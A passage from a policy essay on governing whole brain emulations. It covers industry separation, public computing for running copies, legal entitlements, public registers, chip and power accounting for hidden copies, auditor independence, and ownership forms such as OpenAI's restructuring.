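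An emulation law would need to define control broadly enough to include exclusive contracts, shared directors, large minority stakes and deals that hire away a company's whole staff. It should also require the buyer to show that a merger between scanning, hosting or licensing companies is safe. Khan notes that the five largest technology platforms made over 400 acquisitions in ten years and that enforcers blocked none of them. She recommends reviewing any separation every two or three years, which makes sense in a fast-moving market but also gives lobbyists a regular chance to weaken it. An owner with special voting rights could veto a sale, but only at its own company.

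### When the state gives the orders

Separation does little against a state that can command all three stages. If the laboratory, the licensing company and the host are in one country, officials have to send three orders instead of one. This may slow them down, because more people learn of the plan and three sets of lawyers can challenge it. But three smaller companies might have less money for a long court case than one large company. A government that owned the whole industry could put scanning under its health ministry and hosting under its science ministry, but both ministers would still answer to the same cabinet.

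The stages would be safer in different countries. A government that controlled only the laboratory would then need help from abroad to build a template and run it. This works less well against a state with its own supercomputers, which already has a host and could steal the templates.

Foreign takeovers can also weaken a separation rule that only one country adopts. After the Netherlands ordered its energy companies to split, one of them sold its generation and supply business to Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns. About 60 per cent of Dutch retail customers now buy from companies that own networks in other countries, although Dutch law forbids suppliers from owning networks in the Netherlands. If one country separated its emulation industry alone, a foreign firm with its own laboratories and data centres, perhaps backed by a government, could soon buy that country's licensing companies.

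## Public computing for running emulations

Even if the industry is split up, every copy will still run on a computer owned by some company, which can turn a customer away or stop the machine. A public body could reduce this dependence by owning computing power or buying it for others to use. Governments already do this for AI researchers, but nobody seems to have designed such a programme for emulations, so the existing ones apply only by analogy. They also cover only hosting, so a copy with guaranteed computing time would still need its template and a licence for the modelling software.

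### Who decides who runs

The simplest version is a state-owned cluster. In Britain, universities house and run the public AI supercomputers, while the government decides who may use them. The science ministry, DSIT, is looking for a site for a new £750 million machine, and its *Expression of Interest* (2026) states that the ministry will keep control of the access policy whoever hosts it. If the machine ran emulations, the host university would have little say over whose copies it ran.

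With vouchers, the government decides who qualifies and the holder picks the host, but the host can still refuse. Microsoft has offered American researchers up to $3.5 million in credits, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* (2025), but only for its own cloud, so the credits would not help anyone leave Microsoft. A voucher for a copy should promise hours of running time instead of a sum of money, because a fixed sum would buy half as much time if the price of chips doubled.

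A government can also reserve capacity at private sites. The EU plans to do this at its AI gigafactories, very large data centres that groups of companies will build and run. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) allows the EU to pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, or buy access time worth the same amount, and requires member states to at least match it. Public users get time in proportion to the public money, and the companies keep the rest. The governing board of EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and participating countries fund supercomputers, sets the conditions for the EU's time, with separate rules for strategic and security projects. BTW Media noted that the European Commission had not disclosed how much time public buyers would purchase, for how long or at what price.

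The last version is a duty on private hosts to accept any lawful customer, much as English common law long required innkeepers to take in travellers who could pay, as long as there was room. A host could refuse a copy only on grounds set out in law, and a regulator or court would settle disputes. This costs the government little, but it doesn't help a copy with no money, and a host can easily claim to have no room when one customer needs 20,000 chips. The legislature also decides which customers are lawful. If it banned emulations of certain people, they would lose the duty's protection at every host at once.

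### Five places

At the central estimate of 20,000 chips per copy and $2 per chip-hour, running one copy continuously for a year costs about $350 million. A public cluster of 100,000 chips would run five copies at once, and renting that many chips would cost about $1.75 billion a year. The operators could serve 15 copies by running each for eight hours a day and storing it the rest of the time. Running all 15 at once at a slower speed would not work as well, because each would still need the same amount of memory.

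When there are only five places, whoever allocates them is choosing among individual people. Scientists have reasonable ways to rank proposals for fusion research, but nobody has a comparable way to decide which five minds should run.

Compression could make public hosting affordable. At 15 chips per copy, the bottom of the compressed range, the same cluster would run about 6,600 copies at about $263,000 each per year. At 1,500 chips per copy, the top of the range, it would run 66 copies at $26 million each.

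Part of the case for a public cluster is also weaker if copies are cheap to run, because a copy refused by one company could go to many others. The cluster would then matter mainly to copies that have no money or have escaped from a bad host. The total bill might still be enormous, since running a million compressed copies for a year would cost $263 billion.

### What governments have built

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers time on computers owned by universities, federal laboratories and companies. Its pilot began in January 2024 and has reached about 900 research teams and educators (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*). The slides *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) list 1,360 H100-class chips across five sites, plus some older chips. Together, these chips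 provide about a fifteenth of the computing that one copy of an emulation needs. California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for public computing, puts the whole pilot at around 5,000 H100s.

Companies' gifts to NAIRR look small by the same measure. The cloud firm Voltage Park contributed a million H100-hours, according to NSF, the science agency that leads the programme. That would run one copy for 50 hours. NSF has also awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to coordinate NAIRR. That money is for staff and services, but if it were spent on computing, it would pay to run one copy for 36 days.

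California's CalCompute exists only in law. The 2025 statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, calls for "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", preferably within the University of California. It takes effect only when the legislature funds it, which had not happened by May 2026, according to California Compute. The consortium that is supposed to design the platform must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but it cannot form until the legislature provides the funding.

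Britain's AI Research Resource has two main machines in service: Isambard-AI in Bristol, with about 5,400 chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024. The government expects to have invested about £350 million in them by 2030, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, and has committed £1 billion to expand public computing twenty-fold. The planned £750 million machine would draw up to 30 megawatts. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, roughly what an H100 uses with its share of the servers and cooling, 30 megawatts would power about 21,000 chips, enough to run one copy of an emulation.

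The EU and its partners have invested €2.6 billion in 19 AI factories, which are supercomputers with support staff for researchers and small companies. The largest has up to 25,000 chips, so it could run one copy. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes plans for seven larger sites, four with at least 75,000 chips each and three with at least 100,000. These could run 27 copies at their minimum sizes if no copy were split between sites. The public share of about a third would cover one copy at each site, or seven in all. Bids are due in December 2026 and February 2027.

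| Programme | Advanced chips | Copies at 20,000 chips each | Copies at 15 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, newest chips | 1,360 | 0 | 90 |
| CalCompute | none yet | 0 | 0 |
| Isambard-AI and Dawn | 6,500 | 0 | 430 |
| Largest EU AI factory | 25,000 | 1 | 1,600 |
| One large EU gigafactory (planned) | 100,000 | 5 | 6,600 |

The counts treat every chip as an H100, so they are rough.

Private funding is much larger than public funding. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that even the gigafactories, a public project, would receive up to €10 billion in public funding and are expected to draw at least €20 billion from private investors. So far only about €1 billion of the EU's own share is firm. Nvidia's payment for Hugging Face alone is roughly ten times Britain's £1 billion. If all seven gigafactories opened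 at their minimum size, they would hold 1.5 per cent of the 40 million AI chips forecast for the end of 2026 in the memo on emulation costs.

### When a grant runs out

All these programmes grant computing time to projects of limited length. NAIRR sends each proposal to at least two reviewers, and then a committee with a seat for every organisation that supplies computers matches successful proposals to machines. Researchers must finish within 12 months. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state research funder, recently offered 8 million chip-hours. Applicants scored each other's proposals, and officials could use a partial lottery to choose among the strong ones. UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) capped each project at 1.4 million chip-hours. That would run one uncompressed copy for 70 hours, if Isambard-AI were large enough, or a 15-chip copy for more than ten years.

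The terms give users very little assurance of continued access. UKRI may pause a project to make way for "urgent national requirements", though it promises as much notice as possible. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which covers some of the machines in NAIRR, lets the suppliers "regulate, suspend or terminate" access and does not guarantee that any machine will be available. It also forbids using the machines for financial gain, so a copy hosted on those terms could not earn money to support itself.

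At Empire AI, New York's university consortium, users whose allocation has expired can run jobs on leftover capacity for three months, but any higher-priority job can interrupt theirs. After one month, staff ask them to cut their files to 100 gigabytes. A month later they get a final month's notice, after which the system deletes their files and account. An uncompressed template is about 20,000 times the size of that 100-gigabyte allowance, and even a copy that fits on 15 chips could take up twelve times the allowance.

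These rules are sensible for researchers, who lose some time and apply again, but a copy that loses its computing time stops running. If the host saves it first and somebody restarts it later, it keeps its memories but has missed what happened in the meantime. If the host doesn't save it, it loses everything since the last save. If nobody restarts it, the people who knew it have in practice lost it for good.

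An emulation programme would need to give each copy an enforceable right to running time. The law would name the copy as the holder of the right, specify how much time it is owed and by which public body, and list the only grounds for ending the right. American welfare law offers a precedent. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York had to give welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments, because a person wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting for an appeal. The argument is stronger for a copy, which could not take part in an appeal while it was switched off.

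An entitlement is of little use if the cluster is already full. The law could require anyone who wants to start a copy to first set aside enough money to keep it running. If investments earn 3 per cent a year after inflation, a permanent fund would need about $11.7 billion for one uncompressed copy, or $8.8 million for a copy on 15 chips. The requirement would also stop a captor from filling the public cluster with his own copies and then claiming that each had a right to stay. Copies started illegally would have no fund, but the public would still have to host them, since they did nothing wrong, and try to recover the cost from whoever started them.

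### Moving to another host

An emulation that can move to another host is harder to mistreat. The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, lets cloud customers switch provider on no more than two months' notice, and the move should normally take no longer than 30 days. But the customer of an emulation host would be the licensing company or the employer, so a law for emulations would have to give the emulation itself the right to switch. It would also have to provide some way to use that right, such as a line to an outside advocate that the host must keep open.

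Moving the files is fairly easy. Two petabytes would take about 44 hours over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, and a copy small enough for 15 chips would take less than two minutes. The old host then has to delete its own version, or it will still control a copy. Outsiders would struggle to verify the deletion, as UK Biobank found when it asked institutions to confirm that they had deleted its data.

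Keeping capacity free for displaced copies is much more expensive. Suppose three hosts run five copies each, and each copy needs 20,000 chips. If one host shuts down, the other two would need a total of 100,000 idle chips to take in its copies, at a cost of $1.75 billion a year. If each copy needed 15 chips, the reserve would cost about $1.3 million a year.

### The state's off switch

A government that hosts copies can order its own staff to stop them. It also already has computers that can run other people's templates, so a state captor would not have to seize computers from a company. UKRI's pause clause is unobjectionable for cancer research, but if the users were emulated dissidents, a minister could invoke it by calling a crackdown an urgent national requirement.

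An independent board, rather than ministers, could allocate computing time. California would split the appointments to its consortium, which makes it harder for a governor to control alone. California Compute lists three seats for the Senate Rules Committee to fill. But CalCompute's delay shows that a legislature can halt a public body by not funding it. A board for emulations would need several years' funding in advance, or politicians could shut it down in any annual budget. It would also have to employ the technicians, who might otherwise follow the ministry's orders. Companies that supply the computers have seats on NAIRR's matching committee, but they should probably not have seats on this board, because they could steer computing time away from copies they disliked.

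The EU's safeguards are mostly aimed at companies. At each gigafactory, representatives of the Commission and the funding states must approve any change of control that affects public interests, any move of critical equipment out of the EU and certain deals with foreign users. These approvals would help prevent a firm from selling the site to a captor, but they give governments more power over it. An emulation project would also need a rule that officials cannot stop a copy unless somebody outside government agrees.

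One host's refusal to run an emulation matters less when there are several hosts. The gigafactories should be in at least seven countries, but the same governing board would set the terms for the EU's computing time at all of them. Private partners can also drop out, and in January 2026 NAIRR listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause". The safest mix would probably be private hosts that have a duty to serve, plus public clusters in different countries for copies that cannot pay. A government that switched off its own cluster would then not stop copies that had already moved abroad.

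Courts would have to act before a copy was stopped. Each gigafactory contract must give the EU's Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes, but the parties to the contract are EuroHPC and the companies' representative, so a copy would need the right to bring its own case. The host would also have to keep the copy running until the judges decided. If the case took two years, about as long as Bloomberg's complaint against Comcast, hosting an uncompressed copy would cost $700 million, compared with about $525,000 for one on 15 chips. Storing the copy during the case would save money, but a stored copy could not instruct its lawyer. A court also could not protect a copy that officials switched off in secret if nobody outside the data centre knew it was running.

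## Public registers, audits and counting copies

If officials switched off a copy, a lawyer acting for it would first need proof that it had been running. A public register of copies could provide that proof. Nobody seems to have drafted one for emulations, so the design here borrows from nuclear safeguards, company registers and AI law. One register could list scans, templates, software licences and running copies without controlling any of them. Its entries would be only as reliable as the checks on them.

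### What an entry records

Suppose the institute with 500 templates licenses one of them, a dead surgeon, to a medical school that wants four copies to teach students. The entry might look like this:

| Field | What it records | Who files it |
|---|---|---|
| Template | A fingerprint of the file (a short number computed from its contents), the laboratory that made the scan, and every stored duplicate | The institute |
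| Consent | The terms the surgeon signed, and each copy's own answer | The institute, and an outside advocate for the copies |
| Host | Who owns the building, who operates the chips and who rents them | The host |
| Purpose | The employer and the work | The licensing company |
| Copies allowed | The most copies at one time, counting paused ones, their top speed and an end date | The licensing company, with a daily count from the host |

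The host field needs three names because the firm that owns a computer is often not the one using it. An entry that named only the owner would then send inspectors to the wrong company. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

The licensing company and the host should file their counts separately, so that a false count would require both to lie. Nuclear plants do this with shipments of material. The sender and the receiver each report the weight, and inspectors look into any difference. This stops working if one person controls both companies.

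Each entry could also contain a fingerprint of the one before it, so that altering an old entry would invalidate every later fingerprint. If a regulator deleted the surgeon's entry, anyone with an earlier version of the log could then detect the deletion. Public logs of websites' security certificates work similarly.

Regulators would need to read the whole register, and a copy and its advocate should be able to read the copy's own entry. Deciding what the public can read is harder. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, but police, migration and border agencies file in a section that only the authorities can see. Applied to emulations, that exception would hide the copies that a government would be most likely to run if it captured the infrastructure. Names are also sensitive. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened registers of companies'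 real owners to the public, because it intruded too far on privacy. A workable compromise is to publish the number of copies at each host and for each purpose, including government copies, and keep the names confidential.

### Inspecting a host

Inspectors could visit a data centre, compare the jobs on its chips with the register and talk to the copies. They could cover most of the world's capacity by visiting a few companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

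Inspectors can establish whether a copy agreed to its work only by talking to it. The host could reset or pause unhappy copies before the inspectors arrived, so visits would have to be unannounced. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Six include short-notice inspections when a violation is suspected, and seven include a registry of where chips are. Even a surprise visit would miss a duplicate of the surgeon's template stored on disks in another building.

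### Working out the most copies possible

An outsider who distrusts the host's count can calculate the maximum number of undeclared copies. To do this, they divide the number of chips that no declared use accounts for by the number that one copy needs.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the memo behind the earlier cost estimates, uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2026. If 1 per cent were unaccounted for, that would be 400,000 chips. At 10,000 to 40,000 chips per copy, someone could secretly run 10 to 40 full copies on them, or 20 at the central estimate. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, or 12,500 to 37,500 chips, although their model can't form lasting memories.

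The same 400,000 chips could run about 27,000 hidden copies at 15 chips each, if a brain needs only 10¹⁵ operations a second. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith considered it more likely than not that this is enough to do tasks as well as a human brain, given software that may be very hard to write. Emulating a particular person would probably take more, so 15 chips per copy is closer to a worst case for inspectors than to an expected value.

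Electricity gives a second ceiling, at the earlier figure of about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100.

| Hidden chips | Power | Full copies, at 40,000 to 10,000 chips each | Copies at 15 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 0 | 67 |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 0 to 1 | 670 |
| 400,000 | 560 MW | 10 to 40 | 27,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,400 MW | 25 to 100 | 67,000 |

The full-copy column assumes that the chips for each copy are in one place. If the owner had scattered 400,000 chips in lots of 5,000, those chips might not be able to run even one copy.

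How much work the hidden copies could do depends on how fast they run. At five times human speed, 20 copies that never rested would do as many hours of work as about 420 people on a 40-hour week. The ceiling also covers only copies running at the same time. A host could store most of its copies and run each one for an hour a day, so 20 places would serve 480 copies, ignoring loading time.

To estimate how many emulations a stock of chips could run, counting memory would be more accurate than counting processing speed, because a full emulation runs out of memory first. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into H100s by comparing operations per second. Nvidia's H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so about 11,000 H200s would hold a copy that needs 20,000 H100s. Memory might also be easier for a regulator to count, because only SK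 Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast kind that AI chips use.

One per cent is also optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public sources connect 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in existence to an owner. They think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million, or 5 per cent, untraced. The total is uncertain too, since most of Epoch's sales estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 either way. Between 4 and 8 million of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were probably not running yet, depending on how long installation takes. Epoch also doesn't subtract retired chips. Somebody could divert chips between the factory and the data centre or on the way to the scrapyard.

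### When a count can be trusted

Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which they equate with 10 megawatts, if the owners don't try to hide them. Outsiders can recognise these sites by their cooling equipment, because a hall for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres and hardly any other buildings of that size have cooling towers. At 1,000 chips the equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. In a test they cite, Joshua Clymer's satellite image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below.

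A full copy at 20,000 chips is therefore large enough to find. If engineers could delete enough weak synapses to fit it on 10,000, it would be at the limit of detection. Halving the model once more would make counts of hidden copies unreliable, long before a copy was anywhere near as small as 15 chips.

Copies are harder to count when someone deliberately hides them. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 chips could run two to ten full copies. A captor might also split one copy across several smaller buildings if the connections between them were good enough. Because of signal delay, the buildings would have to be within about 10 kilometres of each other to run the copy at human speed, or 100 kilometres to run it at a tenth of that speed.

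A copy running on 15 H100 chips would draw about 21 kilowatts, less than many roadside car chargers. The strictest of the eight proposals would require monitoring from 16 H100s upwards, so this copy would fall just below the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave gaming cards out of their analysis, though about 50 cards with 24 gigabytes each would match the memory of 15 H100s.

As long as each copy needs many chips to run, a register backed by chip counts could rule out large numbers of secret copies. It could not rule out a single one, which is all a government would need to interrogate a dissident.

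The register would have to start early, because inspectors will later have to search for any chips that leave the factory unrecorded. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a chain of custody, in which each firm along the supply chain documents what it stores and passes on, and inspections and inventory audits at chip factories. TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, so few factories would need inspectors.

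### Nuclear material accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has kept accounts of this kind for decades. It divides a nuclear plant into areas and draws up a balance for each:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If an area starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,940 and has 550 at the end, 10 kilograms are unaccounted for. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, and it aims to detect a loss of that size within about a month if the plutonium is unirradiated. But the 10 kilograms may be measurement error or residue left in the pipes.

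In a large plant, such errors can exceed the amount inspectors need to detect. Marvin Miller, a physicist at MIT, calculated in 1990 that accounting at a plant reprocessing 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year could reliably detect a loss of plutonium only if it was at least about 246 kilograms, enough for some thirty bombs. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai plant was 206 kilograms short after 25 years of operation, a figure it later revised to 59 kilograms. The IAEA compensates for these errors with seals, cameras and inspectors.

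The same calculation works for chips. A host that began with 100,000 chips, received 30,000 and scrapped 5,000 should have 125,000. If inspectors find 124,000, the missing 1,000 are too few to run a full copy but enough to run 67 compressed ones. Counting chips is much easier than weighing plutonium in solution, so the balance should be more exact.

The sum doesn't work for templates, because a thief can copy one and leave the original in place, whereas stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the store. The time limits for detecting theft would also have to be far tighter. The IAEA's limit of a month reflects how long it takes to turn plutonium into a weapon, but a thief with a compressed template and two servers could start a copy the same day. Running at five times human speed, that copy would experience five months of life in one month.

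The IAEA's best-known failure was in detecting undeclared activity, not in measurement. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, where they had regularly visited the declared buildings. The agency's accounts had balanced because they covered only what Iraq had declared. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that accept it. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that, for chips, finding undeclared sites is the first part of the task to become impossible as the relevant size shrinks.

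### Checking what the chips are doing

A chip that appears in the accounts can still run an undeclared copy. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect undeclared AI training. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model in its memory. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and test whether they fit the owner's declared training runs.

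A small sample would be enough to detect an undeclared full emulation. If one copy occupied 20,000 of a host's million chips, inspectors who checked about 150 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that it was using. To have the same chance of finding a copy on 15 chips, they would have to check about 180,000.

Shavit's method also relies on rerunning parts of the declared work, and with an emulation that could mean making a person live through the same hour twice. Inspectors could avoid this by rerunning only one chip's share of the brain, about 4.3 million neurons, for a fraction of a second. They would feed it the recorded incoming signals and compare the results. The host would have to keep those recordings, which would be a partial record of the copy's thoughts.

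*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which sensors outside the chips measure how much computing a site does and inspectors check that declared uses add up to nearly all of it. If a host with 100,000 chips declares four full copies, they should draw about 112 megawatts, plus a little for the idle chips. A fifth copy would raise the reading to about 140 megawatts, but a 1 per cent error at that level could hide 1.4 megawatts, enough to run another 1,000 chips. The load may also vary with how often neurons fire, which would make a fixed figure for each copy less reliable. The Fudan group (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) needed 65 seconds to compute one second of brain time when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times.

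A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require continuous verification of chip use at declared sites. It cites the IAEA's growing reliance on round-the-clock surveillance as a precedent. It would also let inspectors limit the speed of the links between chips, so that a site could serve existing AI models but not train large new ones. That limit would probably stop an unregistered full copy, which needs very fast links, but a copy that fits into two servers would run as before.

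Most of this has not yet been put into practice. Koopmanschap and Barten report practical tests of finding sites. One is Clymer's classifier. They concede that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The other is Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, which uses permits, company documents and satellite images and covers about 15 per cent of the world's AI chips. They expect close monitoring of declared sites to work, since inspectors could cut the power in the worst case, but they describe the details as unfinished. At a site running emulations, cutting the power would stop every copy in the building.

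### Disclosure rules for AI companies

Existing AI laws show what legislators have so far been willing to demand. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who breach these duties up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and it can have a model withdrawn from the market. The Act also requires a database of high-risk systems, but legislators have postponed that part to December 2027 and August 2028.

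The California statute that created CalCompute on paper also requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. They must report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The statute doesn't require an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting. Developers must register with the state from November 2026, according to WXXI News. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions about hiring, promotion or dismissal. A similar duty could require a hospital or ministry to disclose that it employs copies.

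On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would not be breaking the law.

None of the thresholds in the EU and Californian laws would cover an emulation, because they count only the operations used to train a model. At the memo's central estimate, a full copy performs 10²⁵ operations in about six months, but it does so by running, which the thresholds don't count. A law for emulations would have to apply from the moment somebody makes a template or starts a copy.

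### A list of targets

Before the Second World War, the Netherlands had an excellent population register that recorded religion. The German occupiers used it to find Jews, and about three-quarters of the country's Jews did not survive the war. In March 1943 members of the resistance set fire to Amsterdam's register office and destroyed about 15 per cent of the records. A complete register of emulations would be just as useful to a government that turned against them, or to a thief looking for the most valuable template.

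Some fields in a public register are more dangerous to publish than others. The address of a host with 20,000 chips reveals little that a satellite image doesn't, but the address of two servers that hold a dissident could let her persecutors seize or delete her. Names need the most protection, so the public register could list a random number for each template while a separate body kept the list linking numbers to people. If that body split the key to its list across several countries, an invader would get only the numbers. The drawback is that the dissident's family would have to ask that body to find out whether she was running.

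### Who pays the auditor

In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved misleading accounts. Congress responded by barring auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit and by creating a board to oversee auditors.

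The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. In a two-year experiment, some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed rate, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the factories polluted less.

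An emulation regulator could copy this quite closely, with a levy on hosts to fund it. Even then, if five companies own most of the computers and any of them can end its auditor's contract, the auditor risks losing a lot of work. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so auditors who understand the software would mostly come from the companies they audit and hope to return to them. A ban on moving directly between the two would help, but it would further reduce the number of people qualified to do the audits.

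Auditing a government is harder still. States under IAEA safeguards can refuse particular inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced ones. A state that hosts copies should have to give reasons for objecting to an inspector, and an outside panel should decide whether to uphold the objection.

### Power to act on what the register shows

In 1992 IAEA samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The accounting worked, but North Korea then refused access to two suspected waste sites, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. For an emulation host, California's maximum penalty of $1 million would equal about a day's running costs for one full copy.

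Disclosure can help even without penalties. A relative can take a register entry to court, and a rival host can complain about a count that looks wrong. But both depend on someone else having the power to respond, and a captor who controls the courts can ignore the complaints.

Under a stronger arrangement, the key holders would sign an order to start a copy only if it matched an entry in the public register. An unregistered copy would then be difficult to start on approved hardware, whatever the courts did. But whoever keeps the register could delete an entry to get rid of the person it described. A missing entry should therefore block new copies but not stop those already running, as with expired chip rules.

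## Foundations, trusts and golden shares as owners of an emulation project

An emulation project has an owner as well as regulators and key holders, and the owner can replace its managers or sell its assets. Lawyers have devised several kinds of ownership that keep investors from making those decisions alone. OpenAI and Anthropic use some of them to govern AI companies, and the rest come from breweries, drug makers and privatised industries. Nobody designed them for emulations, so they apply only by analogy. They also govern only what the owner holds, so a foundation with 500 scans cannot appoint anyone at a separate software company or host.

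### Who decides under each form

A nonprofit can control a company by choosing its directors. A trust that owns almost none of a company can elect part of its board if the trustees hold a special share with that right. In Denmark, foundations, which have no owners, often hold most of the votes in ordinary trading companies and spend the dividends on research or charity. A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. A golden share lets its holder veto listed decisions, whatever the size of its stake.

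| Form | Who appoints and removes directors | Who can veto | Who can amend the rules | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit that controls a company | The nonprofit's board, which usually picks its own successors too | The nonprofit, on matters the company's charter reserves for it | The nonprofit's board, within charity law | The state attorney general, and occasionally donors |
| Trust that appoints directors | The trustees, for the seats attached to their share | Nobody, unless the charter adds a veto | Whoever the trust agreement names | Whoever the trust agreement or trust law allows |
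| Foundation that owns a trading firm | The foundation, through its majority of votes | The foundation, on anything shareholders decide | The foundation's board, with a public authority's permission | The authority, and the firm's other shareholders on company matters |
| Public benefit corporation in Delaware | Shareholders | Nobody, beyond ordinary shareholder votes | The board and a majority of shareholders | Holders of 2 per cent of the shares, or of $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less |
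| Golden share | Other shareholders, though the holder may get a seat | The holder, on the listed decisions | Other shareholders, with the holder's consent where the veto is concerned | The holder, and anyone the law allows to challenge a veto |

If a Delaware public benefit corporation ran emulations, a pension fund with enough shares could sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose, but a mistreated emulation could not.

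### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no vote. On 17 November 2023 four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computers, offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of staff shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

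OpenAI's board had full legal authority, but it could not run the company without the staff. The staff's threat to leave was credible because Microsoft already had the computers and the right to use OpenAI's technology. Emulation staff who left would also need the scans, which nobody can make again. If no business partner held a readable copy of the scans, the staff would have to leave without them. The board would still have to find people to keep the emulations running.

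Staff can also stop a bad owner by walking out. A project that replaced its staff with copies would lose that check, because a copy can't leave unless another host takes it.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would keep shares but give up control. Two months later a group led by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board refused. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, after talks with the attorneys general of California, where the company is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Investors were pressing for a quick result, and SoftBank had reserved the right to invest far less if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025.

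OpenAI's restructuring closed on 28 October 2025 and turned the company into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26 per cent of the shares, plus a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft got about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors got 47 per cent. The restructuring also removed the old caps on investors' profits.

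The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the OpenAI deal, on several conditions. The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release, and its chair may observe the company's board meetings but has no seat on the board. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major governance changes.

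The safety condition is stronger than anything in ordinary company law. However, when the deal closed, every Foundation director, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except for the committee's chair. The people who could dismiss the company's directors were therefore mostly those directors themselves. In practice, the outside check is the two attorneys general, who are elected politicians with many other cases.

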